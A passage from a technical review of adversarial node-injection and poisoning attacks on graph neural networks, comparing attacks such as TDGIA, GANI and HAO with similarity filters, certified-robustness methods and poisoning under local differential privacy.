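| Graph | Nodes | Fake nodes as a share of all nodes | Weighted accuracy before | Weighted accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-CUP 2020 | 659,574 | 0.08% | 68.6 | 60.5 |
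| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 0.30% | 71.3 | 58.5 |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 0.21% | 95.6 | 88.1 |

On the KDD-CUP graph, TDGIA lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while the best attack from the competition lowered it by 3.7.

The injection rates understate the budget because they count fake nodes but not their links. On ogbn-arxiv, each of the 500 fake papers could have up to 100 links, while the average real paper has about 14. The fakes could have 50,000 links in total, more than one for each of the 48,603 test papers. On the KDD-CUP graph, many of the defended models removed nodes with close to 100 links, so the researchers limited each fake to 88.

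Poisoning attacks are harder to test at this scale because each measurement requires training a new model. Even when the attacks made only small changes around single targets, Ngo and colleagues could fully evaluate only three of seven on ogbn-arxiv within their limit of 120 hours.

Shared benchmarks make results easier to compare by fixing the data and rules in advance. The best known is the Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB), which Zheng and colleagues released in 2021. According to Ngo and colleagues, it mainly covers global evasion attacks and leaves out poisoning and targeted attacks. A strong result on GRB is therefore no evidence that an attack works after retraining. GRB also has its own versions of Cora and Citeseer, with continuous features. In QUGIA's tests, the GRB version of Cora was easier to attack than the original. At an injection rate of 5%, the score after the attack was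 76.5% on the GRB version and 81.5% on the original.

Ngo and colleagues' own 2026 benchmark covers both poisoning and evasion, with more than 453,000 experiments. It tests changes to links and features rather than injected nodes, but two of its findings apply to any targeted attack. Undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the targets with the most links, a group that the usual choice of targets tends to leave out. The benchmark also includes a simple attack that picks links by degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate. Against defended models on graphs with high homophily, this was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Unless a complicated attack beats a baseline like this, its success can't be credited to its design.

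### Graph transformers and fake-news graphs

A graph transformer lets every node use information from every other node, not just its neighbours. It gets information about links from positional encodings, numbers that describe a node's place in the graph, such as its degree or its distance from other nodes. A fake node can therefore influence distant nodes directly, and its links can change other nodes' encodings.

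In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) tested five of these models with adaptive attacks, each designed for a specific model. The attack treats each possible link as a probability so that it can follow a gradient, which means a node can have a fractional number of links, such as 3.4. But many encodings exist only for whole numbers. A model may have one learned vector for nodes with three links and another for nodes with four. For a node with 3.4 links, the attack mixes 60% of the first vector with 40% of the second. After 125 gradient steps, it converts the probabilities back into whole links.

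The injection tests use two collections of fake-news graphs, one about politics and one about celebrities. Each graph is a tree, with a news story at the root and a node for each user who retweeted it. The model classifies the story as real or fake. The attacker copies users, along with their real features, from other graphs in the collection and adds them as if they had also retweeted the story. This makes the fake nodes more realistic than invented ones.

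Changing 2% of the links halved the accuracy of some models. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, though one transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust. The adaptive attack was usually stronger than one designed against a GCN surrogate and then transferred, so an attack that fails against a transformer may have been designed against the wrong surrogate.

A random search was allowed as many model queries as the adaptive attack, so extra computation alone does not explain the adaptive attack's advantage. The test used only 50 graphs and four seeds, so one graph changes the accuracy in a single run by 2 points. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the scores do not measure poisoning. Foth and colleagues consider poisoning more relevant to transductive tasks, for which graph transformers are rarely used.

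### What should a reported result include?

Published results on injected nodes seldom combine retraining, repeated splits, a common budget and an attack adapted to the victim. A reader can still judge a poisoning result if it gives at least the following:

- The victim's accuracy before and after the attack on the original test nodes, with the variation over several splits and seeds.
- The number of fake nodes, links and non-zero features, and whether the fake nodes have labels in training.
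- The loss from random fake nodes under the same limits.
- The accuracy of both the original and the retrained model on the poisoned graph, and preferably of the retrained model after the fake nodes are gone.
- How the researchers tuned the victim and, for a targeted attack, how many links the targets have.

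## Can defenders tell fake nodes from real ones?

Defenders can often find fake nodes designed purely for damage, because such nodes differ from their neighbours. An attacker who makes the fakes more like their neighbours does less damage to undefended models but can get past defences that rely on this difference. Chen and colleagues showed both effects, but only for evasion attacks. For poisoning, the main evidence is GANI, an attack that kept most of its effect against two such defences on Cora.

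### Why freedom exposes the attacker

Chen and colleagues argue that injecting nodes is at least as damaging as editing links because the attacker can choose a fake node's features. They prove that a fake node can copy the effect of any link an attacker might add.

Suppose an attacker wants to link the target $u$ to an existing paper $v$. Instead, the attacker adds a fake paper $w$ and links it to both. In a one-layer GCN without the ReLU, the fake has the same effect on the target as the new link would if

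$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v + 1}}\,X_v.$$

The 3 is the fake's two links plus one, and $d_v$ is the number of links $v$ already had, plus one. If $v$ had four links, the factor is $\sqrt{3/6}$, or about 0.71, so each of the fake's feature values needs to be about 71% of $v$'s. The proof extends this to more layers. Once the fake matches the added link, the attacker can keep changing the fake's features to do more harm.

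The theorem assumes that the GNN is linear with fixed weights, that the budget is far smaller than the graph, that both attackers find their best strategy, and that every node has at least one link. If $v$ had no links, the factor would be 1.22, and the fake node's features might fall outside the permitted range.

The result is less favourable to injection than it sounds, because the proof counts one fake node as equal to one changed link even though the fake node brings two links. The proof also requires continuous features, so it doesn't apply when each feature records only whether a paper contains a given word.

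### A measure of similarity

Changing the fake's features to do more harm also makes the fake less like its target. To measure this, Chen and colleagues compare each node's features with the weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \frac{r_u \cdot X_u}{\|r_u\|\,\|X_u\|}, \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}.$$

This is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. It can be negative only if some features are negative. It needs no labels, unlike the share of neighbours in the same class.

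In this example, a target paper contains words 1, 2, 3 and 4 and has three real neighbours, A, B and C. An attacker is considering two fake papers, F and G. Every paper has four words, so the cosine similarity between two papers is the number of shared words divided by four.

| Neighbour | Words | Similarity to the target | Filter with a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.75 | Keeps the link |
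| B, honest | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 0.50 | Keeps the link |
| C, honest | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | Removes the link |
| F, fake | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 | Removes the link |
| G, fake | 4, 8, 9, 10 | 0.25 | Keeps the link |

If all the neighbours have the same degree, the target's $h_u$ is 0.53 with only the honest papers. Adding F lowers it to 0.44. Adding G instead raises it to 0.57, because G contains word 4, which none of the honest neighbours has. A defender who looked only for falling similarity would therefore miss G, even though three of its four words are unrelated to the target.

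### What the theorem says about filtering

Chen and colleagues also prove that a similarity filter can cancel the advantage of injection. The filter removes every link whose similarity is no higher than the lowest in the original graph. The attack in the theorem first copies the links added by a link-editing attack. It then changes the fake nodes' features by projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in small steps and keeps the features within the permitted range. Against the filter, this attack does no more damage than the link edits it copied.

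The proof uses idealised features that reveal each node's class. A node has the value 1 for its own class and $-1/(C-1)$ for each of the others, where $C$ is the number of classes. The similarity between two nodes is then 1 if they share a class and $-1/(C-1)$ if they don't, or about −0.17 with seven classes. Paper C shows that real features are much less tidy.

The theorem compares two attacks, so it doesn't guarantee that the filtered model will classify the target correctly. It also assumes the defender knows the lowest similarity in the original graph, which is hard to find if the graph already contains fakes. Since the filter removes links at that lowest value, it always removes at least one honest link.

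The proof also sets aside the case in which the fake node's similarity stays above the threshold. Chen and colleagues call this unlikely, because the attacker would keep changing the features to do more damage. But an attacker who knows about the filter has a good reason to stop before the similarity falls below the threshold.

### Filters, weights and robust averages

In the example, the filter removes one fake neighbour and one honest one, so the fakes' share of the neighbourhood falls only from two in five to one in three.

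A defence can also give less weight to dissimilar neighbours. If the weights of A, B and G are proportional to their similarity, G gets 17% of the neighbours' total weight (0.25/1.5) instead of 33%. GNNGuard combines this weighting with a filter. Chen and colleagues built a faster version, EGuard, which compares only linked nodes instead of every pair in the graph. Their RGAT model filters by feature similarity and gives the remaining neighbours equal weight.

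Other defences change how the model combines the values of a node and its neighbours. Taking the median instead of the average limits the effect of a few extreme values. If a node and its neighbours have the values 1, 1, 1 and −4, the average is −0.25 but the median is still 1. This works only while the fakes are a minority. When Wang and colleagues linked ten fakes to a Citeseer paper with three or four real neighbours, the median would have been a fake node's value.

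Fang and colleagues describe two more defences of this kind. RGCN represents each node's hidden values as a probability distribution and gives less weight to nodes whose values are more uncertain. SimPGCN balances information from a node's links against information from nodes with similar features.

Chen and colleagues found that a GCN's accuracy on Cora averaged 36.6% across all their evasion attacks, compared with 65.0% for GNNGuard, 64.3% for EGuard and 66.6% for RGAT. On the clean graph, the GCN scored 85.0% and the three defences scored between 83.6% and 85.8%, so the filters lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points when there was no attack. But a plain neural network that ignored links was 61.8% accurate, so using the filtered links added only 2.5 to 4.8 points under attack.

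### The attacker's answer: a penalty for lost similarity

To get past these defences, Chen and colleagues added a similarity term to the attacker's loss. They call the result the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO):

$$\min\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{w} h_w.$$

The sum covers the $n_f$ fake nodes, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker values resemblance relative to damage. If $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker cares only about damage.

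Suppose the attacker can add only one fake node, F or G, and links it only to the target. F lowers the target's margin by 3 and has a similarity of 0, while G lowers it by 2.4 and has a similarity of 0.25. With $\lambda = 1$, F scores −3 and G scores −2.65, so the attacker picks F. With $\lambda = 4$, F still scores −3 but G scores −3.4, so the attacker picks G, giving up a fifth of the damage to keep the link. The attacker's choice switches from F to G at $\lambda = 2.4$.

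The penalty had a large effect in their tests. The table shows percentage accuracy under the evasion attack TDGIA, with and without the penalty, for the best model of each type of defence. The combined defences add training on slightly altered features or rescaling of each node's hidden values, and some also include a filter.

| Graph | Filter, clean graph | Filter, TDGIA | Filter, TDGIA with penalty | Combined defence, TDGIA with penalty | Model that ignores links |
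|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.4 | 57.0 | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer | 74.9 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 72.5 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 88.3 | 74.8 | 90.4 | 84.1 |
| Arxiv | 70.8 | 64.5 | 49.4 | 63.6 | 52.5 |

On all four graphs, the penalty lowers the best filtered model's accuracy below that of a model that ignores links. The combined defences do much better. Even on Cora, where the most effective attack lowers their best accuracy to 75.3%, they are still much more accurate than the model that ignores links.

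The number of links per fake matters as much for detection as the number of fakes. On Cora, Chen and colleagues added only 60 fakes, or 2.2% of the nodes, but allowed each one 20 links, about five times the average. These links equalled 23% of the original total. Fang and colleagues object that although HAO preserves local similarity, it can still change the degree distribution or produce features of the wrong type. A defender could probably notice 60 new papers with 20 links each without measuring similarity.

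A targeted attack can succeed with far fewer links overall. On Aminer, an academic network with 659,574 nodes, Chen and colleagues attacked 800 chosen nodes with 150 fakes of up to 50 links each, or 0.02% of the nodes and 0.26% of the links. With TDGIA, the best filter's accuracy on these targets fell from 51.3% to 25.8% when the penalty was added. The 7,500 links average about nine per target, slightly more than the average node's degree, so fakes could make up half of a typical target's neighbours.

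### Does the penalty help when fakes are few?

The penalty helped much less in a 2025 test that allowed fewer links. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* limited each fake node to no more links than the average node has. The table shows the results on Cora, averaged separately over three undefended models and three defended ones (GNNGuard, EGuard and RGAT). AGIA, an attack by Chen and colleagues, uses gradients to choose links. These were evasion attacks, and the scores probably leave out nodes that each model already misclassified.

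| Attack | Undefended, 1% fakes | Defended, 1% fakes | Undefended, 5% fakes | Defended, 5% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 98.8 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 98.4 |
| TDGIA with penalty | 99.6 | 99.2 | 92.9 | 90.9 |
| AGIA | 97.4 | 99.3 | 92.0 | 98.1 |
| AGIA with penalty | 98.5 | 98.0 | 92.3 | 91.0 |
| QUGIA | 95.6 | 95.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |

With 5% fakes, the penalty makes TDGIA 7.5 points more effective against defended models and 3 points less effective against undefended ones. With 1% fakes, the penalty adds only 0.6 points against defended models. So an attacker who has a very small budget and doesn't know whether the victim uses a filter has little reason to use the penalty with TDGIA.

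QUGIA does almost equally well with and without a defence, probably because its fake nodes are near-copies of their targets, so a similarity filter removes little.

The type of feature also affects how well the attack works. With 5% fake nodes and the penalty, AGIA reduces defended models' accuracy to 91.0% on the original Cora, where features are binary, and to 82.8% on the GRB version, where they are continuous. Gradients are better suited to small continuous changes than to adding or removing whole words.

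### GANI against two defences

Fang and colleagues tested poisoning, so they trained each defended model on the graph containing the fake nodes. The defences were SimPGCN and the Jaccard filter, which removes links between nodes whose features overlap too little before training. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after GANI added 5% fake nodes.

| Graph | GCN | Jaccard filter | SimPGCN |
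|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.6 → 77.3 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 82.9 → 78.8 |
| Citeseer | 72.9 → 70.3 | 72.9 → 70.5 | 75.5 → 70.8 |
| Cora-ML | 85.4 → 80.8 | 85.4 → 80.9 | 84.9 → 81.0 |
| Pubmed | 86.5 → 83.9 | 86.5 → 84.1 | 87.9 → 87.3 |

The Jaccard filter prevents about a fifth of the accuracy loss on Cora and almost none elsewhere. SimPGCN prevents about a third of the loss on Cora and most of it on Pubmed. On Citeseer, SimPGCN loses more than the undefended GCN (4.7 points compared with 2.6) but still ends up slightly more accurate.

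GANI has no penalty for lost similarity and was not built to evade either defence. The features it gives its fake nodes probably explain why they get past the filter. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two papers share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. An average Cora paper has about 18 words, so two papers that share one word have a similarity of 1/35, or 0.03, and two that share six have a similarity of 0.2. Papers in other classes are likely to use some of the common words that GANI gives its fakes.

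This limits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that filters easily stop ordinary injection attacks. They tested attacks that optimise continuous features, which makes the fake nodes unlike their neighbours. GANI skips that step and loses little effectiveness, because most of its damage comes from its choice of links.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence that fails against an attack designed without it in mind clearly has a weakness, but one that withstands such an attack isn't necessarily robust, since the attack may have failed for reasons that an informed attacker could easily fix. On Cora, the best filtered model loses 2.3 points under TDGIA alone and 28.8 under TDGIA with the penalty, so testing only the first attack would have missed more than nine tenths of the loss.

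The first result still has some value because it shows that the filter stops an attacker who runs published code unchanged, and that a better-informed attacker has to work under a new constraint. The filter also does little harm on a clean citation network, so an operator may want one even if it does not stop every attack.

Even HAO is only partly adaptive. Chen and colleagues designed the fakes against an ordinary GCN, without using the filter's threshold or its gradients. The penalty is also based on average similarity, so some fake links can still fall below the threshold. A stricter test would let the attacker optimise against the defended model and keep every fake link just above the threshold. The combined defences might do worse in that test, because the attacks in the table were not designed for them either.

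Chen and colleagues also gave the filters an advantage by choosing thresholds that worked well on both clean and attacked data. They used 0.1 in most cases and 0.15 or 0.2 for some models and graphs. A real defender may have no examples of the attack to use for tuning.

### Why poisoned training data are harder to check

Chen and colleagues left poisoning out of their experiments, partly because the defender may have no clean graph for comparison. In that case, a threshold based on the poisoned graph could already reflect the fake nodes.

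High training accuracy does not show that the training labels are correct. Chen and colleagues replaced labels in Cora with random ones and trained a two-layer GCN for 1,000 epochs. Even when every label was random, the model memorised the labels and reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training nodes. An operator needs a separate set of nodes with trustworthy labels to notice the problem.

They also argue that no one would train a model on heavily poisoned data. That may be true of a graph with random labels, but the argument is less convincing for a graph with 1% fake nodes, which an operator could easily train on without noticing them.

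Poisoning can also interfere with the defence. EGuard compares nodes' hidden values after the first layer, which depend on weights that the model may have learned from fake nodes. Training on a fake node could in principle make its hidden values similar to those of its neighbours. The Jaccard filter avoids this problem because it compares the original features, which training can't change.

Removing links isn't enough if the fakes have labels, as they do in NIPA. A filter that removed every fake link from a 1% attack on Cora-ML would still leave the fakes with about 9% of the training labels. The defender would also have to remove the fakes from the training set, or at least stop trusting their labels.

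### Honest neighbours who differ

A similarity filter relies on linked real nodes resembling each other. Chen and colleagues consider it implausible for medical papers to cite many linguistics papers, which is reasonable for medicine as a whole. But a paper on speech loss after a stroke might cite many, and a filter could remove the links that make it unusual.

The problem is greater in graphs where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. On the clean Chameleon graph, where only about a quarter of neighbours share a class, the best filtered model was 61.9% accurate, compared with 65.2% for the best model in a wider group of defences. On Squirrel, a similar graph, the figures were 37.3% and 43.9%. On Cora, the difference was 0.3 percentage points.

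However, how often neighbours share a class doesn't determine how similar their features are. Cora's neighbours share a class about 80% of the time, and their average feature similarity is 0.59. Reddit's share a class 78% of the time, but their average similarity is only 0.31. Chameleon's average similarity is 0.62, slightly higher than Cora's, even though its neighbours share a class less often. An operator therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether a feature filter will suit a graph.

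HAO also helped on Chameleon, making attacks up to 25 points more effective against filters, but the gains on Squirrel were smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that GNNs may still learn some other form of similarity in these graphs, such as neighbours with the same mix of classes around them.

### False alarms and account age

Accuracy after filtering does not measure how many fake links a defence caught or how many honest ones it removed. This matters most when an operator wants to suspend accounts, because suspending an honest user does far more harm than ignoring one of their links.

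False alarms are hard to avoid when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000 established accounts, 100 honest new ones and 10 fakes. A test that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the 1,100 honest accounts would flag 9 fakes and 55 honest accounts, so only 14% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

Account age can improve these odds. Every fake node is new when the attack begins, so the operator could apply the same test only to the 110 new accounts. It would still flag 9 fakes but only 5 honest users, so 64% of the flagged accounts would be fake. Phone numbers, payment records or shared devices could narrow the search further. None of this evidence depends on the features and links that HAO disguises.

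Comparing accounts with one another would also help against some attacks. A check for duplicates would find GANI's fakes, since those of the same class have identical features. QUGIA's fakes closely resemble their targets, so an operator could look for new accounts that are suspiciously similar to a neighbour. An attacker who knew about these checks could vary the features more, but the attack would probably do less damage.

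Age also gives the operator a way to limit poisoning without identifying any fakes. Removing every account created since the attack began also removes every fake and its links. An operator could train only on accounts that are at least six months old and use newer ones only when making predictions. During those six months, new fakes could distort the averages used in predictions but not change the model's weights. The operator would lose recent training data. The attacker could respond by waiting or buying old accounts, but either would make the attack slower or more expensive.

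## What damage can a defender rule out in advance?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for a node stays the same under every attack within a stated budget. On small citation networks, current certificates cover some predictions against poisoning with about 1% fake nodes, but none with 5%.

Similarity filters withstood the first attacks researchers tried, but failed once attackers added a penalty for lost similarity. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that holds for every attack within its budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A node without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof may be too weak to cover it.

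The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given budget. At a budget of zero, certified accuracy equals the defended model's ordinary accuracy.

### Certification by voting

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PGNNCert, which trains many models on different parts of the graph and takes a vote among their predictions. If each fake node can change only one model, a few fake nodes cannot overturn a large majority.

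Suppose 100 models vote on a paper's subject, and the leading class wins by 60 votes to 40. At worst, a fake node moves one vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two.

| Fake nodes | Votes for the leading class | Votes for the runner-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | Original prediction |
| 9 | 51 | 49 | Original prediction |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
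| 11 | 49 | 51 | Changed prediction |

In general, if the two classes have $n_A$ and $n_B$ votes, the prediction is safe against $\rho$ fake nodes when

$$\rho \leq \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Here $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the leading class. The margin can't exceed the number of models, so 100 models can't certify a prediction against more than 50 fake nodes.

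To limit each fake node to one model, PGNNCert treats every link as two one-way links. A hash function, which turns a node's ID number into a seemingly random number, assigns each node to one model. Only that model uses the links leading out of the node, so a fake node can pass its features to its neighbours in only one model, however many links it has. This way of dividing the links comes from *AGNNCert* (2025), a defence against evasion.

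A second version of PGNNCert assigns links, rather than nodes, to models. A fake node with five links could then change five models, so the 60–40 vote would be safe against only one such fake.

The proof assumes that the fake nodes are unlabelled. Each model trains on all of the nodes and their features but only some of the links, so a labelled fake would enter every model's training loss and could change every vote. The certificate therefore does not cover attacks such as NIPA and NICKI, whose fakes have labels.

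The certificate still works when a defender has only the poisoned graph, because the theorem covers deleted nodes as well as added ones. If the vote on the poisoned graph is 60 to 40, deleting any nine unlabelled nodes would not change the result. So if the attacker added at most nine such nodes, the prediction must be the same as on the clean graph.

### Why is a graph harder to split than a set of images?

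Voting works well for images because each image is a separate record and there are plenty of them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Splitting it into 1,000 groups leaves 50 images for each model, and the vote still has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels.

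Graphs have far fewer labels to divide among models. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues divided 843 training labels among 80 models, so each model had about ten labels to learn seven classes. Accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN.

Splitting the links leaves each model with little of the information that a GNN is designed to use. Dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 links into 50 groups, one per model, gives each model about 160 links for 2,810 nodes, so most nodes have no neighbours. With more than about 30 groups, the models' vote was less accurate than a plain neural network that ignores links.

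Gosch and colleagues developed ST-GPA, in which each model predicts missing labels and adds links between nodes that it predicts are in the same class. This restored accuracy on Cora-ML to about 80% with divided labels and 76% with divided links. The method relies on homophily, and in tests on artificial graphs it helped only when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class.

ST-GPA certifies predictions against changed labels and changed links between existing nodes, but not against injected nodes. Extending it to injected nodes would be difficult because one fake node could change many votes. The fake node would appear in every group, where the guessing step could give it a label or new links.

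### Smoothing by random deletion

Randomised smoothing also uses a vote, but each model trains on a random version of the whole graph. In *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), Lai, Zhu and colleagues delete each node with probability $p_n$ and each link with probability $p_e$, then train a model on what remains. They repeat this 1,000 times.

If the deletions cut every fake node off from the real ones, the attack has no effect on that model's vote. A fake node is cut off if the noise deletes the node itself, or if it removes each of its links by deleting either the link or the node at the other end. For $\rho$ fakes with at most $\tau$ links each, Lai and colleagues calculate the probability of cutting them all off as

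$$\tilde{p} = \left[p_n + (1-p_n)(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\right]^{\rho}.$$

The proof assumes that all the other models vote for the runner-up. If the two leading classes have vote shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ on the clean graph, the prediction is safe when

$$\tilde{p}\,p_A > \tilde{p}\,p_B + (1 - \tilde{p}).$$

For example, suppose an attacker adds ten fakes with five links each, and $p_n = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.8$. The noise cuts off all ten fakes 91% of the time, so the leading class must be ahead by just over 10 percentage points. With 50 fakes, the probability falls to 62%, and the lead must exceed 62 points. If the noise deleted only links, with the same $p_e$, it would remove all 50 links of the ten fakes in about one in 70,000 random graphs.

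The noise also deletes or isolates real nodes. At these settings, this happens to a node with five links in 99% of the random graphs, so most models must classify the node from its own features. A second version of the method leaves isolated nodes out of the vote. It certifies more predictions but assumes that the attacker adds no more links to a node than the node already had. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover attacks like AFGSM's, which can link ten fakes to a paper with only three or four neighbours.

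The guarantee from Lai and colleagues holds whatever features the fake nodes have. Their labels probably don't matter either, since training leaves out isolated nodes, although Lai and colleagues don't discuss labelled fakes. Unlike PGNNCert's guarantee, theirs is statistical, because the 1,000 models only give an estimate of the true vote shares.

Certificates for evasion can cover much larger budgets. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) certifies a whole set of nodes together, because an attacker has to use the same fake nodes against all the targets. With 5% fake nodes on Citeseer, this guaranteed that 81.2% of predictions would not change, up from 0%, and the calculation took about a minute. The proof relies on fixed model weights, so it doesn't apply to poisoning.

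### Certificates that analyse training

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presents QPCert, which analyses how poisoned data affect training instead of holding a vote. It uses the result that an infinitely wide neural network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a simpler classifier based on similarities between nodes, known as the neural tangent kernel.

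QPCert calculates how far the attacker could change each similarity, then uses an optimisation program to bound the worst result that training could produce. If the prediction stays the same even in that case, QPCert certifies the node. For a network of finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

QPCert covers limited changes to the features of existing nodes, not new nodes or links. The program needs two yes-or-no variables for each labelled node, so it slows down quickly as labelled nodes are added. The experiments on real graphs used only 10 or 20 labelled nodes per class. When the attacker could make small changes to unlabelled nodes, most GNNs had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored links.

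| Method | Covers poisoning? | Covers injected nodes? | Limits on fake nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGNNCert, divided by node | Yes | Yes, if unlabelled | No limit on links or features |
| Node-aware bi-smoothing | Yes, and evasion | Yes | A cap on links; any features |
| Collective certificate | No, only evasion | Yes | A cap on links; any features |
| ST-GPA | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| QPCert | Yes | No | Not applicable |

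### Certified accuracy and its cost

For the version of bi-smoothing that leaves out isolated nodes, the table compares certified accuracy (%) with the accuracy (%) that Lai and colleagues measured under HAO, the attack with a penalty for lost similarity. Each fake node can have up to five links.

| Fake nodes | Share of Cora-ML's nodes | Cora-ML, certified | Cora-ML, under HAO | Citeseer, certified | Citeseer, under HAO |
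|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 53.3 | 77.8 | 40.8 | 70.0 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 42.9 | 77.6 | 31.5 | 68.5 |
| 30 | 1.0% | 30.0 | 77.5 | 19.8 | 69.3 |
| 40 | 1.3% | 12.5 | 77.0 | 6.5 | 68.1 |
| 50 | 1.7% | 2.1 | 76.2 | 0.7 | 67.7 |

On the clean Cora-ML graph, the smoothed model was 78.4% accurate, compared with 81.6% for a GCN. On Citeseer, it was slightly more accurate than the GCN.

PGNNCert does better at a similar budget. With 60 models on Cora-ML, it reached a certified accuracy of 58.8% at a budget of 25. Its node-divided version outperformed both versions of bi-smoothing in a direct comparison with up to five links per fake node. That version lowered a GCN's clean accuracy from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and by at most one point on the other three node-classification datasets.

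It also needs less computation, because 50 or 60 models are enough, whereas bi-smoothing trains 1,000. ST-GPA uses up to 800 models when it divides the links. At the speeds Gosch and colleagues report, training them one after another would take about 25 minutes on Cora-ML and 15 hours on ogbn-arxiv. Training would take longer with more guessed links, which most of their tests added.

A network that ignores links is a stronger baseline for these certificates. Gosch and colleagues reran PGNNCert on its original data splits and found that its certified accuracy against link changes was below such a network's ordinary accuracy on every dataset. In their main tests on Cora-ML, the network was 74.0% accurate, compared with 58.8% for PGNNCert. The network trains only on the features of labelled nodes, so no number of unlabelled fakes can change its predictions for real nodes. A defender worried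 only about unlabelled fakes would therefore get a stronger guarantee by ignoring the links. Labelled fakes could still poison that network, so a certificate that covers them would be more useful.

### How do these budgets compare with real attacks?

Attack studies usually inject between 1% and 10% fake nodes, while these poisoning certificates stop at or soon after 1% on Cora-ML. Even at 1%, the budgets don't quite match, because NIPA's fake nodes average 5.7 links each on that graph and the bi-smoothing results allow only five.

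Covering a 5% budget of fake nodes on Cora-ML would require certifying predictions against about 140 fakes. A defense based on voting would need at least 280 models, each with fewer than 30 of the graph's links. If bi-smoothing still counted predictions for isolated nodes, it would have to cut off each fake in more than 99.5% of its random graphs, and it would isolate most real nodes almost as often.

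The certified number of fakes doesn't grow with the graph unless the defender trains more models. Twenty-five fakes are 0.9% of Cora-ML's nodes but 0.13% of PubMed's. The certificates are more useful against targeted attacks, which need fewer fakes. AFGSM's ten unlabelled fakes are within the number PGNNCert can certify against, wherever the attacker links them.

Above the certified budget, the worst possible damage is unknown. With 50 fake nodes on Cora-ML, bi-smoothing guarantees 2.1% accuracy, but the smoothed model's measured accuracy under HAO was 76.2%. The worst attack could leave accuracy almost anywhere between those figures. HAO may understate the possible damage because it was not designed against the smoothed model, and the certificate may overstate it by assuming that every vote a fake node might influence goes to the runner-up class.

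It is also unclear whether the low certified accuracy of voting defences reflects a real weakness or an overly cautious proof. Metattack made 40 changes to Cora-ML, more than PGNNCert could certify, but lowered the defence's accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%. Gosch and colleagues also found that an attack designed against a single GCN did little damage to ST-GPA. An attack designed against the whole vote would be a stronger test, but there is no established way to calculate gradients through the splitting of the graph and the training of hundreds of models.

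## How do fake users attack learning on privately reported graphs?

Some systems train a GNN under local differential privacy (LDP), where each user's device adds random noise to the data before sending it, so the server never receives anyone's real data. This protects honest users if the server is hacked or its operator snoops. But it also lets fake users choose what they report, and because honest reports are already noisy, the server has trouble recognising false ones.

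### Answering a question with noise

Suppose an app asks users whether they have a certain illness. Under a method called randomised response, each device sends the true answer with probability $p$ and the opposite answer otherwise. If $p$ is 75%, a "yes" proves little about any one person, since a quarter of healthy users send it too.

The privacy budget $\epsilon$ measures the protection. For any two true answers $x$ and $x'$ and any report $y$, a method $M$ must satisfy

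$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \leq e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(x') = y].$$

At $p = 75\%$, ill users are three times as likely as healthy ones to send "yes", so $e^{\epsilon} = 3$ and $\epsilon$ is about 1.1. A smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise and more privacy.

The server can correct for the noise on average. With $y = 1$ for "yes" and $y = 0$ for "no", it counts each report as

$$\frac{y - (1-p)}{2p - 1}.$$

If each user answers truthfully with 75% probability, a "yes" counts as 1.5 and a "no" as −0.5. On average, an ill user then contributes 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, and a healthy user contributes 0.

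A fake user who lies about the illness but lets the app add noise also contributes 1 on average, while one who skips the noise and always sends "yes" contributes 1.5. Imola, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Robustness of Locally Differentially Private Graph Analysis Against Poisoning*, found that when users report how many links they have, attackers also do more harm by faking the noisy report than by faking the data behind it.

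This advantage grows quickly as $\epsilon$ falls:

| $\epsilon$ | Chance of a true answer | Value of a "yes" | Value of a "no" | Chance that two honest reports of one link disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.05 | −0.05 | 9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.58 | −0.58 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.5 | −9.5 | 50% |
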